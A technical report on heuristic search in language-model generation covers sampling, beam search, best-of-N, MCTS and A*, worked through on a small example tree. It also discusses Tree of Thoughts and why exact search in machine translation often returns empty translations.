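# Heuristic search in language-model generation: when A*, beam search and tree search beat sampling

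## How a language model writes, and what search adds

Heuristic search in language-model generation is a family of methods that extend several unfinished versions of a text, compare them with a score and drop the weaker ones. A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. Most applications draw one token, add it to the text and run the model again, until a special token marks the end. Search uses more computation on the same model in the hope of a better answer. Some of the algorithms are older than today's models. Beam search was used in machine translation for years, and Monte Carlo tree search came from game-playing programs. Their use on step-by-step reasoning, especially in mathematics and programming, is more recent. A simple alternative there is to draw many complete answers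 independently and choose one.

### From next-token probabilities to a text

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Hugging Face's tutorial *How to generate text* treats this product as the basis of all the usual generation methods. Suppose a two-token answer can begin only with A, which has probability 0.6, or B, which has probability 0.4. After A, the most probable second token has probability 0.3. After B, it has probability 0.9. The most probable text beginning with A then has probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the most probable text beginning with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

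Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Here it takes A, then the token with probability 0.3, and ends with a text of probability 0.18. It misses a text starting with B that is twice as probable. The model's probabilities are correct, and A is the more likely first token. But A's probability is spread over many endings, which greedy decoding doesn't take into account because it looks only one token ahead.

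Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. On the small tree it produces the 0.36 text in 36% of runs, the 0.18 text in 18%, and something else in 46%. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that the model first computes a raw number for each token, the logit, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities; dividing the logits by the temperature before this conversion sharpens or flattens the result. This is the same as raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling them to sum to 1. The chance of A rises from 0.6 to 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.55 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

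On the small tree, lowering the temperature makes the most probable text less likely to appear. At temperature 0.5, the 0.36 text appears in at most 31% of runs, because temperature acts on one token at a time and strengthens A's existing lead. The usual cut-offs can exclude that text entirely. Top-k sampling draws only from a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. With p at 0.5, that set would contain only A, so sampling would never reach B.

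### The tree of all possible texts

All the texts a model could write form a tree. Its root is the prompt, each branch adds a token, and each node is a prefix, meaning the prompt and everything written so far. A path from the root to an end is a chain, or one complete answer. The small example has two prefixes below the root and a few chains, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens, so every practical method must leave nearly all of the tree unvisited.

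For reasoning problems, researchers usually search a coarser tree, in which each move adds a whole step of reasoning, such as a line or a paragraph. One step might subtract 4 from both sides of an equation. Researchers choose where a step ends partly for convenience. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits Llama-3.1-8B's answers at line breaks, but splits the Qwen3 models' answers into blocks of 512 tokens, or 128 for programming tasks. According to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short moves allow more flexible guidance but make the tree branch more and require more computation, while long moves give less precise feedback.

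A program can list every possible next token with its probability, but there are too many possible next steps, such as paragraphs, to list. A search over steps therefore has the model write a few continuations, perhaps four, and chooses among them. These continuations are the candidate set, and the search cannot choose a good step at that point if the model did not write it.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies every way of using extra computation on an answer by where in this tree the computation goes. The extra computation can lengthen a single path, as when a model keeps reasoning and correcting itself within one text. It can complete many paths and choose among them. Or it can extend some unfinished prefixes in preference to others, which is what this report means by search. Systems often combine these, most commonly by searching first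 and then choosing among the completed paths.

### The algorithms in brief

Best-of-N draws N chains independently and returns the one that a final scorer ranks highest. The final scorer may be a separately trained model, the same language model prompted for a judgement, or a program that runs tests on code. If the final scorer on the small tree is the probability of the text, best-of-8 returns the 0.36 text in 97% of runs, because the probability that all eight draws miss it is 0.64^8, or about 0.03.

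Majority voting, often called self-consistency, also draws N chains but needs no scorer. It reads the final answer off each chain and returns the most frequent one. The idea is that correct chains tend to reach the same answer, while incorrect chains tend to reach different ones. Despite the name, an answer can win with far less than half the votes. The method works only where a program can tell whether two answers are the same.

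Beam search moves through the tree level by level. At each depth, it extends every prefix it holds, scores the results, keeps a fixed number of the best (the beam width) and permanently discards the rest. With a width of 1 and probability as the score, it is greedy decoding. With a width of 2, it keeps both A and B and finds the 0.36 text. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives this as the advantage of beam search, which can reach a probable text whose first token is not the most probable one.

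Best-first search keeps a list of all the prefixes it has reached and always extends the one with the highest score, whatever its level in the tree. On the small tree, it extends A first and finds nothing above 0.18. B, at 0.4, now has the highest score on the list, so the search extends B and finds 0.36. A* is the best-known algorithm of this family. It scores each prefix by adding an estimate for the rest of the path to the total so far.

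Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) gathers statistics about the tree over repeated visits. Each round starts at the root and walks down to a promising prefix. The model adds a new step there, and either a scorer rates the result or the model completes the chain and the algorithm judges its end. The algorithm then passes the rating back up the path, updating the average rating and visit count of every prefix on it. On the way down, a common rule picks the branch with the highest value of v + c × √(ln m / n), where v is the branch's average rating, n is its number of visits, m is its parent's number of visits, and c is a constant that controls how strongly the rule favors exploration. If branch A has an average of 0.6 after eight visits, branch B has 0.5 after two, and c is 1, the rule gives A about 1.14 and B about 1.57. The next visit therefore goes to B, although A has the higher average. Unlike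 beam search, MCTS can return to a branch it had neglected.

Beam search, best-first search and MCTS all need a heuristic, a score used to decide which prefix to extend next. The heuristic that takes the least compute is the prefix's probability under the language model. Hariri and colleagues point out that this ranks prefixes by how likely the model is to write them and does not directly measure whether they are useful for the task. Work on reasoning therefore relies heavily on trained scorers. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a chain for correctness. A value model estimates the chance that a prefix will end in a correct answer.

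### Coverage and accuracy

Coverage is the share of problems for which a method produces at least one correct chain, whether or not it returns that chain. Accuracy is the share of problems for which the answer it returns is correct. When the method returns one of its own chains, accuracy cannot exceed coverage.

Suppose that each text in the small tree gives a different final answer and that the correct one has probability 0.18. Sixteen draws include it at least once in 96% of runs, so coverage is nearly complete. Majority voting still usually fails, and more draws make failure more likely, because the wrong text with probability 0.36 comes up twice as often on average.

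Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found something close to this in practice. They drew up to 10,000 chains per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 128 problems from the MATH collection. Between 100 and 10,000 chains, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the largest accuracy gain from majority voting or reward models was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Some of that coverage is probably luck, since the test checks only the final answer. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solved 0.27% of the problems with one chain, reached 57% coverage with 10,000. In an example from Xiao and Zhu, a chain gets the right answer by accident when it concludes from 2x + 4 = 10 that x is half of 10, then subtracts 2 for no reason and gets 3.

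Newer models still have a gap between coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct chain, and accuracy, but it is smaller. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 chains per problem on 186 problems from 2025 and 2026 mathematics competitions. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached 94.62% coverage and 86.56% accuracy when a scorer without access to the reference answers made the final choice. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at medium reasoning effort, reached 91.94% and 75.81%. A poor final scorer can make accuracy lower than it would be with a single chain. On an earlier set of 120 problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 solved 75.56% with one chain. Choosing the chain with the highest average token log-probability out of 80 lowered that to 65.83%, although coverage had risen to 91.67%.

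Search affects both coverage and the choice of the final answer. A good heuristic can raise coverage by steering computation towards prefixes that lead to correct chains, and a bad one can lower it by discarding them. The same scorer often makes the final choice too. Xu and colleagues, for example, use one model both to guide the search and to pick the answer at the end, so an error in that model can misdirect the search and also lead to the wrong answer being picked.

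### What a comparison must count

Beating best-of-N with ten times the computation is weak evidence for a search method, so a comparison needs to measure computation as carefully as accuracy. The most common measure is the number of tokens the model generates, including those in branches that the search later abandons. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) sets its budget in output tokens over the entire search. Its experiments used Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode off, because long reasoning would have used up much of the budget.

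Search uses computation to score candidates as well as to generate them. Best-of-16 calls its final scorer 16 times. A beam search of width 4 that tries four continuations of each prefix over 20 steps makes up to 320 calls. The computation this adds depends on the size of the scorer and how much it reads and writes at each call. Wei and colleagues approximate the computation of both generator and scorer as twice the number of parameters times the number of tokens. On that estimate, a scorer with 7 billion parameters needs nearly as much computation per token as a generator with 8 billion. Search can save some computation when branches share a prefix, because they can reuse the model's stored computations for it.

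Ranking the methods by running time can give a different order than ranking them by tokens generated. Xu and colleagues measured both with Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter PRM, aiming for 16 finished chains per problem and averaging over three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. Best-of-N generated about 15,100 tokens per problem and took 1.19 seconds. Beam search generated only 69% as many tokens but took 2.66 seconds. MCTS generated 4.3 times as many tokens as best-of-N and took 13 times as long. The chains in best-of-N are independent, so the hardware can generate them all at once. Beam search has to wait for scores after every step, and MCTS needs earlier ratings to choose where to search next. The token counts cover only the generator, so they understate the computation used by methods that call their scorer often.

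A method that uses few tokens may still keep a user waiting, and comparing methods at the same number of finished chains does not equalise their compute or running time. When those are equal, the argument for search is that it can waste fewer tokens. One wrong step can spoil everything after it, yet best-of-N finishes a chain even if it went wrong in the second line. A scorer that detected the mistake immediately would let search use those tokens to extend better prefixes.

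Judging partial answers saves computation but risks discarding good ones, because a half-written answer gives the scorer less information than a finished one. If a heuristic on the small tree wrongly prefers A, a beam search of width 1 that follows it discards B and every chain below B, however much computation remains. Best-of-8, using the same amount of computation on finished chains, would have started at least one of them with B in 98% of runs. For the same computation, is it better to judge partial answers or only finished ones?

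## What A* guarantees, and which of its conditions text breaks

A search that judges partial answers can miss the best answer by dropping its prefix too early. A* provably avoids this by postponing unpromising prefixes instead of discarding them. It can stop with most of the tree unexplored and still prove that no unexplored answer has a lower cost than the one it found. The proof requires a heuristic that never overestimates the remaining cost. It also relies on properties that road maps have but texts have only in part.

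### The algorithm and its proof

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced A* with the example of finding the shortest road route between two cities. The cities are the nodes of a graph, and each road between them has a cost. For every node n that it reaches, A* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cheapest path from n to the goal. On a road map, h(n) can be the straight-line distance, since no road is shorter. The algorithm keeps a list of open nodes, which it has reached but not yet expanded, and works as follows:

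1. Put the start on the open list.
2. Take the open node with the lowest f, choosing a goal if there is a tie.
3. If that node is a goal, stop and return the path to it.
4. Otherwise expand it, which means generating its successors, computing f for each and adding them to the list. Then go back to step 2.

If step 4 finds a lower-cost path to a known node, A* keeps that path and, if necessary, reopens the node. A* applies the stopping test in step 3 when it removes a goal from the list, not when it first adds it.

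If a heuristic is admissible, meaning that h(n) never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* never returns a path that costs more than the cheapest one. Let C be the cost of the cheapest path. Until A* has followed that path to the goal, some node n on it is open. In a tree, only one path leads to n, so g(n) is exact. (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael prove that in a graph there is always such a node with an exact g.) Since h(n) is at most the true remaining cost, f(n) is at most C. The f of a finished path is its full cost, because no cost remains, so any finished path that costs more than C has a higher f than n. A* takes the lowest f first, so it takes n before it would return the costlier path.

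Consistency is a stricter condition, which requires that the estimate never fall by more than the cost of a move. In an example from Hart, Nilsson and Raphael that violates it, the estimate falls from 8 at the start to 1 at the next node, but the move costs only 6. The first estimate already implies that the whole route costs at least 8, yet f at the next node is only 6 + 1 = 7. With a consistent heuristic, A* never has to reopen a node.

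Hart, Nilsson and Raphael also argued that, ties aside, no equally informed algorithm could guarantee the cheapest path while expanding fewer nodes. Dechter and Pearl (1985), in *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A\**, found a gap in the argument. Another algorithm can use information from one part of the graph to detect that the estimate in another part is too low, while A* uses each estimate unchanged. They showed that A* is the most efficient algorithm of this kind when the heuristic is consistent, but that no algorithm is always the most efficient when the heuristic is merely admissible.

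### Three heuristics on the small tree

A* minimises a sum of costs, while the probability of a text is a product. Taking the negative natural logarithm of each probability turns the product into a sum, so the most probable text has the lowest total cost. On the small tree, A has a cost of 0.511 and its best ending adds 1.204, so the text with probability 0.18 has a total cost of 1.715. B has a cost of 0.916 and its best ending adds 0.105, so the text with probability 0.36 has a total cost of 1.022.

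| Estimates | f(A) | f(B) | Prefixes expanded | Text returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(A) = 0, h(B) = 0 | 0.511 | 0.916 | A, then B | probability 0.36 |
| h(A) = 1.1, h(B) = 0.1 | 1.611 | 1.016 | B only | probability 0.36 |
| h(A) = 1.1, h(B) = 2.0 | 1.611 | 2.916 | A only | probability 0.18 |

With no lookahead, A* works like best-first search on probability. It expands A, then B, and returns the 0.36 text. If it stopped as soon as a finished text appeared, it would return the 0.18 text. The second pair of estimates lies just below the true remaining costs. With these estimates, A* expands B first and never expands A, because every text that begins with A costs at least 1.611.

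In the third row, h(B) is an overestimate. Its value of 2.0 implies that the best ending after B has a probability of about 0.14, when the true probability is 0.9. A* therefore finishes the text through A and returns it before B reaches the front of the list. B would have stayed ahead of the 0.18 text if h(B) had been below 0.799, which allows an overestimate of up to 0.693. This margin is the logarithm of 2 because the best text is twice as probable as its rival. The more probable the best text is relative to its rival, the larger the overestimate can be without changing the result.

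### What an inaccurate estimate costs

A* finds the cheapest path with any admissible heuristic, and the heuristic's accuracy determines how much work that takes. Dechter and Pearl restate the rule that A* eventually expands every open node whose f is below the optimal cost and never expands one whose f is above it. With h = 0 on text, it must therefore expand every prefix that is more probable than the best finished text. If that text has probability p, at most 1/p prefixes of any given length can be more probable, because the probabilities of all prefixes of that length add up to at most 1. For the small tree, where p is 0.36, the limit is two prefixes at each depth. For a text of 100 tokens with an average cost of 1 per token, it is about 10^43, which is too high to be useful in practice.

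How fast A*'s work grows with the depth of the goal depends on the accuracy of its heuristic. Pearl (1981), in *Heuristic Search Theory*, surveyed results for an idealised tree in which every node has m branches, every edge has length 1 and a single goal lies at depth N. With a perfect heuristic, A* reaches the goal in N expansions. If the estimate is never wrong by more than a fixed amount, the work still grows only in proportion to N. If the error grows in proportion to the remaining distance, the work grows exponentially. To keep the growth polynomial, the typical error must grow no faster than the logarithm of the distance.

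When errors are random, the average work also depends on the width of the tree. Pearl reports that if each node has m children, the work is exponential when, at every node, the chance that the relative error exceeds some fixed amount is greater than 1/m. On average, more than one child of each expanded node then looks much better than it is, so the false paths multiply. With 50,000 branches at each node, A* could therefore avoid exponential work only if large errors occurred at no more than about one node in 50,000.

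Text fits this model only loosely. Most of the 50,000 possible next tokens are so improbable that their cost alone keeps them at the back of the list. But a good answer usually has many paraphrases of similar probability, whereas Pearl's tree has one goal. If the heuristic underestimates by more than the difference in cost between a paraphrase and the best text, A* has to expand the paraphrase's prefixes as well. Dechter and Pearl identify this as a general weakness of admissible search, which spends disproportionate time on roughly equal candidates.

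Unequal move costs can make A* expand more nodes. Wilt and Ruml (2011), in *Cost-Based Heuristic Search is Sensitive to the Ratio of Operator Costs*, tested A* on a puzzle that requires sorting a row of numbers by reversing its first few entries. A* needed 69 expansions when every reversal cost the same, and 3,711 when a reversal cost the sum of the numbers it moved. They attribute the increase to low-cost moves. If the heuristic underestimates by e at some node, and b moves of cost d are always available below it, A* opens at least b^(e/2d) extra nodes before it leaves that region, unless paths meet or reach dead ends.

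Near-certain tokens are low-cost moves of this kind, since a token with probability 0.99 has a cost of only 0.01. But the probabilities after any prefix add up to 1, so b equally probable tokens must each have a cost of at least ln b. With this minimum cost, the formula limits the number of extra prefixes to e raised to half the heuristic's error, so an error of 20 still allows about 22,000. Wilt and Ruml's result also assumes that the estimate cannot rise by more than the cost of a move, which holds for consistent heuristics when every move can be undone. Appending a token cannot be undone, so a heuristic for text may rise sharply as soon as a step goes wrong, and A* can then leave that branch immediately.

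Besides expanding nodes, a search has to compute h. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael pointed out in 1968 that this may take more effort than it saves, and suggested a cruder but quicker distance formula for such cases. The same trade-off applies to every call to a scorer in language-model search.

### Giving up some optimality for speed

Weighted A*, which Pohl developed around 1970, multiplies the heuristic by a number W greater than 1, so that f = g + W × h. According to *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011), this favors nodes closer to a goal, so the search goes deeper sooner and often finds a nearly optimal path in a small fraction of the time A* takes.

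If h is admissible, weighted A* returns a path that costs at most W times the optimum. The earlier proof needs one change. The open node on the cheapest path now has an f of at most g plus W times the true remaining cost. This is at most W × C, so the search takes that node before any finished path costing more than W × C. Dechter and Pearl's version also covers inadmissible heuristics. If the estimate never exceeds 1 + ε times the true remaining cost, the path found costs at most 1 + ε times the optimum.

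A route at most 10% longer than the shortest is often good enough, but for text, a factor on the cost becomes a power of the probability. If the best text has a cost of 100 and W is 1.1, weighted A* may return a text with a cost of 110, which is about 22,000 times less probable. On the small tree, the estimate of 2.0 for B is 19 times the true value, so the bound guarantees only a cost below about 19.4. The returned text costs 1.715, which is well within the bound, but it isn't the most probable text.

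### Which conditions text meets

Log-probability meets the requirement that costs add up along a path, though A* does not strictly need additive costs. Holte and Zilles, in *On the Optimal Efficiency of Cost-Algebraic A\**, cite a 2005 proof by Edelkamp and colleagues that A* with an admissible heuristic remains optimal in any "cost algebra". This is roughly a way of combining costs in which extending two paths by the same move never reverses their order.

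Averaging the cost per token is not such a rule, although it is often used to offset the drop in a text's total probability with each added token. In the small tree, the average cost per token is 0.511 for A and 0.916 for B. The 0.18 text averages 0.857, so a search with no lookahead takes it off the list before B and returns it, even though the 0.36 text, which starts with B, averages only 0.511. B's average falls as the text grows, so it gives no lower limit on the finished text's score.

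A* also needs every move to cost at least some fixed amount above zero, or it might follow an endless path whose total cost stays low. A loop of tokens that each have probability 0.999 can run for 1,000 tokens at a total cost of about 1. A limit on length ensures that the search ends.

Recognising a goal is easy if the aim is the most probable text, because a special token marks the end. A* then guarantees that no finished text is more probable than the one it returns, but that text may be incorrect. If a program can check answers, A* can treat wrong texts as dead ends and continue, and the first text to pass is the most probable correct one. If the correct answer on the small tree is the 0.18 text, A* rejects the 0.36 text and returns the 0.18 text next. Without a checker, it would stop at the 0.36 text.

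Step 4 of the algorithm generates all successors of a node, which is possible for tokens but not for steps of reasoning. In a search over reasoning steps, the proof therefore covers only the tree the model sampled. Suppose A and B are whole steps and the model draws four candidates for the first step. In 13% of runs all four are A, and A* then cannot reach B with any heuristic.

On a road map, many routes pass through the same city, and A* needs to keep only the shortest route to it. Some older language models allow similar pruning. A trigram model computes the probability of each word from the two words before it, so if two prefixes end in the same two words, any continuation multiplies both their probabilities by the same factor, and the search can safely drop the less probable prefix. Today's language models read the whole prefix. A single different word early on can change the probabilities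 of everything that follows, so the search can't merge the two prefixes into one node, and the graph becomes a tree. The proof that A* is optimal still holds and is even simpler, but without merging, the search has more prefixes to consider.

### Lookahead from a simpler model

Chelba and Jelinek faced this problem in speech recognition in the late 1990s. Their language model, described in *Recognition Performance of a Structured Language Model*, tracked the grammatical structure of everything said so far and was too slow to score every possible transcript. They had a recogniser with a trigram model do a first pass and store its hypotheses in a lattice, a compact graph whose links carry words with their acoustic and trigram scores. They then used A* to search the paths through the lattice with the better model.

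Chelba and Jelinek computed the lookahead with a backward pass through the lattice, which found the best trigram score that any path from each node could still collect. This took little computation because the value depended only on the node where a prefix ended, not on how the prefix got there. Since the better model usually gave the right words a higher probability than the trigram model did, they added a fixed bonus for every remaining word. Because they were maximising a score rather than minimising a cost, an admissible estimate could be too high but never too low. Theirs was admissible only if the trigram score plus the bonus was at least the better model's score for every word, and a bonus based on the average difference between the models cannot ensure that. They also limited the open list to 30 prefixes.

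In Chelba and Jelinek's tests on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, these compromises slightly raised the error rate. With the trigram model alone, an exact method got 41.3% of words wrong and A* got 41.6%. Both used the same scores, so the difference came from the search. Combining the two models lowered A*'s error rate to 40.3%. When the better model instead chose among the trigram model's 25 best complete transcripts, the error rate was 40.9%.

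The 25 transcripts also served as a check on the search. In 585 of 2,427 sentences, at least one of them scored higher than the transcript A* returned. In 310 of those cases the lookahead had underestimated the better path's score, and in the other 275 the path had been dropped from the list of 30. The true number of failures may be higher, because a better path could lie outside the 25. Yet the higher-scoring transcripts in these 585 sentences contained more wrong words overall than the ones A* had found, so better search would have raised the score but made the transcripts worse.

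A companion paper, Chelba and Jelinek's *Structured Language Modeling for Speech Recognition*, applied the same decoder to Wall Street Journal text, and the error rate fell from 13.7% to 13.0%. Choosing the path closest to the correct transcript in every lattice would have given 3.3%, so most of the remaining errors came from the choice of path rather than the lattice.

### Tree of Thoughts in classical terms

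An open-ended answer has no lattice in which a search can look ahead. In Tree of Thoughts, introduced by Yao and colleagues in 2023, a language model proposes reasoning steps, called thoughts, and judges which partial solutions to pursue. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, describes this and related methods in terms of A*.

In this translation, a state is the whole sequence of thoughts, because the model needs all of them to write the next one. The successor function is a prompt for a few possible next thoughts, and running it again can produce different ones. The cost g can be the number of thoughts, the negative log-probability of the text, or zero where no natural cost exists. The goal test can be a program, a simulator or another prompt to the model.

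The heuristic is the part of A* that fits language-model search least well. In A*, h estimates the remaining cost, so lower is better, whereas most Tree of Thoughts systems use a rating of how promising a partial solution looks, where higher is better. Adding that rating to g, the cost so far, makes no sense. Sharon suggests converting it to a cost, for instance by taking the negative logarithm of an estimated chance of success.

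Sharon illustrates the scheme with a block-stacking puzzle. Block A lies on B, B lies on C, and the goal is to have C on B. After two moves, A is on the table and B is on A. The model proposes three next moves. A validity check removes the first, placing A on C, because B is on top of A. Placing C on B reaches the goal, with g = 3 and h = 0, so f = 3. Moving B to the table also gives g = 3, but the model estimates one more move after that, so f = 4. The search takes the move with the lower f, placing C on B, and finishes.

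In the same example, moving B to the table leaves all three blocks there, an arrangement the search could have reached in two moves by putting B on the table straight away. A classical planner would recognise that both routes reach the same state and drop the longer one, but a tree search over texts treats them as separate prefixes and may explore both. Sharon lists reliably detecting such duplicates as an open problem.

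Sharon classified nine published systems by these components. None computed its heuristic from an explicit model of the problem, the way a road planner computes straight-line distance. All of those with a heuristic used a language model or another trained estimator, even where a program could check the final answer. In the three systems for mathematics, the check compared the result with a reference answer, which the search could not have used. Sharon also says that Q* and ToolChain*, which run A* over reasoning steps, lack A*'s guarantee because their heuristics are estimates.

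Let v be the probability that the model, continuing at random from a prefix, ends in a correct answer. Because v is the sum of the probabilities of all correct endings, it is at least as large as the probability of any single one, so the negative logarithm of v never exceeds the cost of the most probable correct ending. That makes it an admissible heuristic. With g as negative log-probability and a program to recognise correct answers, A* would return the most probable correct chain. A trained value model breaks this guarantee because it only approximates v. Where it puts the chance of success too low, it can overestimate the remaining cost and postpone the right prefix, as the estimate of 2.0 did for B.

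## Searching for the most probable text

A* needs a score to optimise, and every language model already supplies one, the probability of the text, so searching for the most probable text requires no trained scorer. Machine translation programs traditionally had this goal and approximated it with beam search, which examines only a small part of the tree. When researchers ran an exact search in 2019, they found that the most probable translation was often empty, so bad translations could not all be blamed on beam search missing more probable ones.

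### Beam search and exact search

Over tokens, beam search can consider every possible next move. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, write the algorithm as a recursion, in which k is the beam width and t counts the tokens:

- Y(0) contains only the prompt.
- C(t) contains every text in Y(t − 1), extended by every token in the vocabulary.
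- Y(t) contains the k most probable texts in C(t).

A text that has reached its end token enters the next round unchanged and is ranked there against longer texts. The search can stop when the most probable text in the beam is finished, because every further token lowers the probability of the unfinished ones.

The limit that applied to A* with h = 0 also gives a beam width that is certain to find the best text. If that text has probability p, at most 1/p candidates in one round can have a probability of p or higher, so a beam at least that wide never drops the text's prefix. On the small tree, the best text has probability 0.36 and 1/0.36 is about 2.8, so a width of 2 is enough. A text with a probability of 1 in 15,000 may need a width of 15,000.

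Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, use a different method to find the exact answer. They first run beam search and take the probability of the text it returns as a threshold. A depth-first search then follows one branch at a time to its end, skips any prefix whose probability is below the threshold, and raises the threshold whenever it finds a more probable finished text. Skipping is safe because adding tokens can never raise a text's probability. On the small tree, a beam of width 1 sets the threshold at 0.18. The depth-first search finds nothing better below A, enters B because its probability of 0.4 is above the threshold, and finds the 0.36 text. Meister and colleagues rely on the same property but use Dijkstra's algorithm, which is A* with h = 0.

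### Search errors and model errors

Exact search let Stahlberg and Byrne separate two kinds of error. In a search error, the algorithm misses the most probable text. In a model error, as the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) defines it, the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. Suppose the correct answer on the small tree is the 0.18 text. The model makes an error by ranking the 0.36 text above it, and greedy decoding makes a search error by missing the 0.36 text. The two errors cancel out, so the user gets the correct answer.

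Stahlberg and Byrne found this cancellation on a large scale. They trained a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to translate English into German, and tested it on all 2,169 sentences of a 2015 news benchmark. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to the human translation | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
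|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that, for more than half the sentences, their translation model gave its highest probability to a translation consisting of the end token alone. Beam search never returned these empty translations, but only because it failed to find the most probable text. They concluded that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

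The result also held in three other systems, where the empty translation was the most probable one for 25.8% to 47.7% of sentences. The strongest system had the lowest rate. The problem was most common with long source sentences, and almost all of those over 40 tokens had an empty translation as their most probable one.

Exact search still favoured short translations when it could not choose empty ones. When Stahlberg and Byrne required at least a quarter as many tokens as the source sentence, it produced a cluster of translations 30% to 50% as long as the source. They then fixed the length. This makes exact search much slower, because the best complete translation found so far is less probable and the search can skip fewer prefixes. They therefore report results for only 48.3% of the test sentences. On these, exact search scored 37.0 at the length beam search had chosen, the same as beam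 search, and 37.9 at the length of the human translation. This suggests that most of the loss in quality came from comparing texts of different lengths. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, a common correction, raised exact search's score from 27.2 to 36.4, still slightly below ordinary beam search.

### How an empty text can rank highest

In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) ran exact search on a Chinese-to-English model. For one input, a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the empty translation had a log-probability of −7.91, so sampling would produce it about once in 2,700 attempts. The most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had a log-probability of −9.60, or about 1 in 15,000. The empty translation is the most probable single output, despite being rare, because all the reasonable wordings of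 the headline share the rest of the probability.

Yoshida and colleagues argue that this would happen even in a perfectly trained model. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, and that a small share of the training examples contain one of ten useless texts instead, such as an empty one. Each good abstract then has a probability of about 1 in 10^30. Once the share of bad examples passes 7.9 × 10^-30, a model that reproduced its data exactly would give a useless text the highest probability. If there were only 20 good outputs, as for a short sentence to translate, the share would have to pass one third.

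Their measurements fit this explanation. As source sentences got longer, the probability of an empty translation fell more slowly than the number of valid translations grew, so empty translations ranked first more often. By the definition above, this is still a model error, but better training on the same data would not remove it.

The most probable outcome of a long random process can also be unlike its usual outcomes. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, for which the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 51. Similarly, a text made only of the most probable tokens is predictable throughout, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) links this to the flat, repetitive output of greedy decoding and beam search. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language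 Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) summarises several earlier studies in which quality rose with probability up to a point and then fell.

Sampling has the opposite weakness. In another example from Yoshida and colleagues, the training data are 100-word stories, and each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. Samples from a perfect model would contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 would contain none. The most probable story would have no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Searching for the most probable text therefore helps when errors are numerous and varied, but hurts when a few bad texts recur in the same form.

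### Why a wider beam can give worse translations

In the first round of the Thai example, the end token competes with every possible first word. A beam of width 5 drops it, since at least five first words are likely to have a probability above 1 in 2,700. A beam wider than about 2,700 cannot drop it. An empty translation in the beam keeps the same probability while the unfinished translations lose probability with every token, so it ends up the most probable. Translations that stop halfway through a sentence benefit in the same way, and at smaller beam widths.

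Widening the beam can make translations much worse. Meister and colleagues tested an English-to-French model on 1,000 sentences, and its BLEU score fell from 36.42 at beam width 5 to 36.30 at width 10, 32.83 at width 100 and 14.66 at width 500. Translation researchers call this decline the beam search curse.

Beam search often misses the most probable text even with a very wide beam. In Stahlberg and Byrne's test, beam search of width 100 took ten times as long as width 10 and still made search errors on 53.62% of sentences. Stahlberg and Kumar (2022), in *Jam or Cream First?*, tested a German-to-English model and found that the share of sentences with search errors stayed at around 20% even at very large widths. Exact search on that model scored 23.7, against 39.6 for beam search of width 4, and it scored lower than beam search in all six translation directions they tested.

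Stahlberg and Kumar also changed the model. An ordinary language model divides a total probability of 1 among the possible next tokens, so two equally good translations can get at most half each. They trained models that instead estimate, separately for each token, the probability that it continues some valid translation. Several translations can then all score close to 1. With one setting of this training method, exact search reached 39.1 BLEU on German-to-English and beam search 39.3. The drop at large beam widths disappeared too, although other settings gave the best BLEU with an ordinary beam. This is good evidence that much of the problem comes from the ambiguity of translation combined with a score that divides probability among alternatives.

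### What a narrow beam favors

If beam search finds good translations while missing the most probable ones, its narrowness must be adding some preference of its own. Meister and colleagues looked for an objective that beam search solves exactly. They start from the surprisal of a token, its negative log-probability, which is the quantity A* uses as a cost. For greedy decoding, the objective is

log-probability of the text − λ × the sum, over all tokens, of (surprisal of the chosen token − lowest surprisal available)²

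When the weight λ is large enough, greedy decoding finds the highest-scoring text. On the small tree, starting with B is more surprising than starting with A by 0.405, so the text with probability 0.36 scores −1.022 − 0.164λ. The text with probability 0.18 has no penalty and scores −1.715, which is the higher score for any λ above about 4.2. Meister and colleagues prove a corresponding result for wider beams, with sets of k texts in place of single texts.

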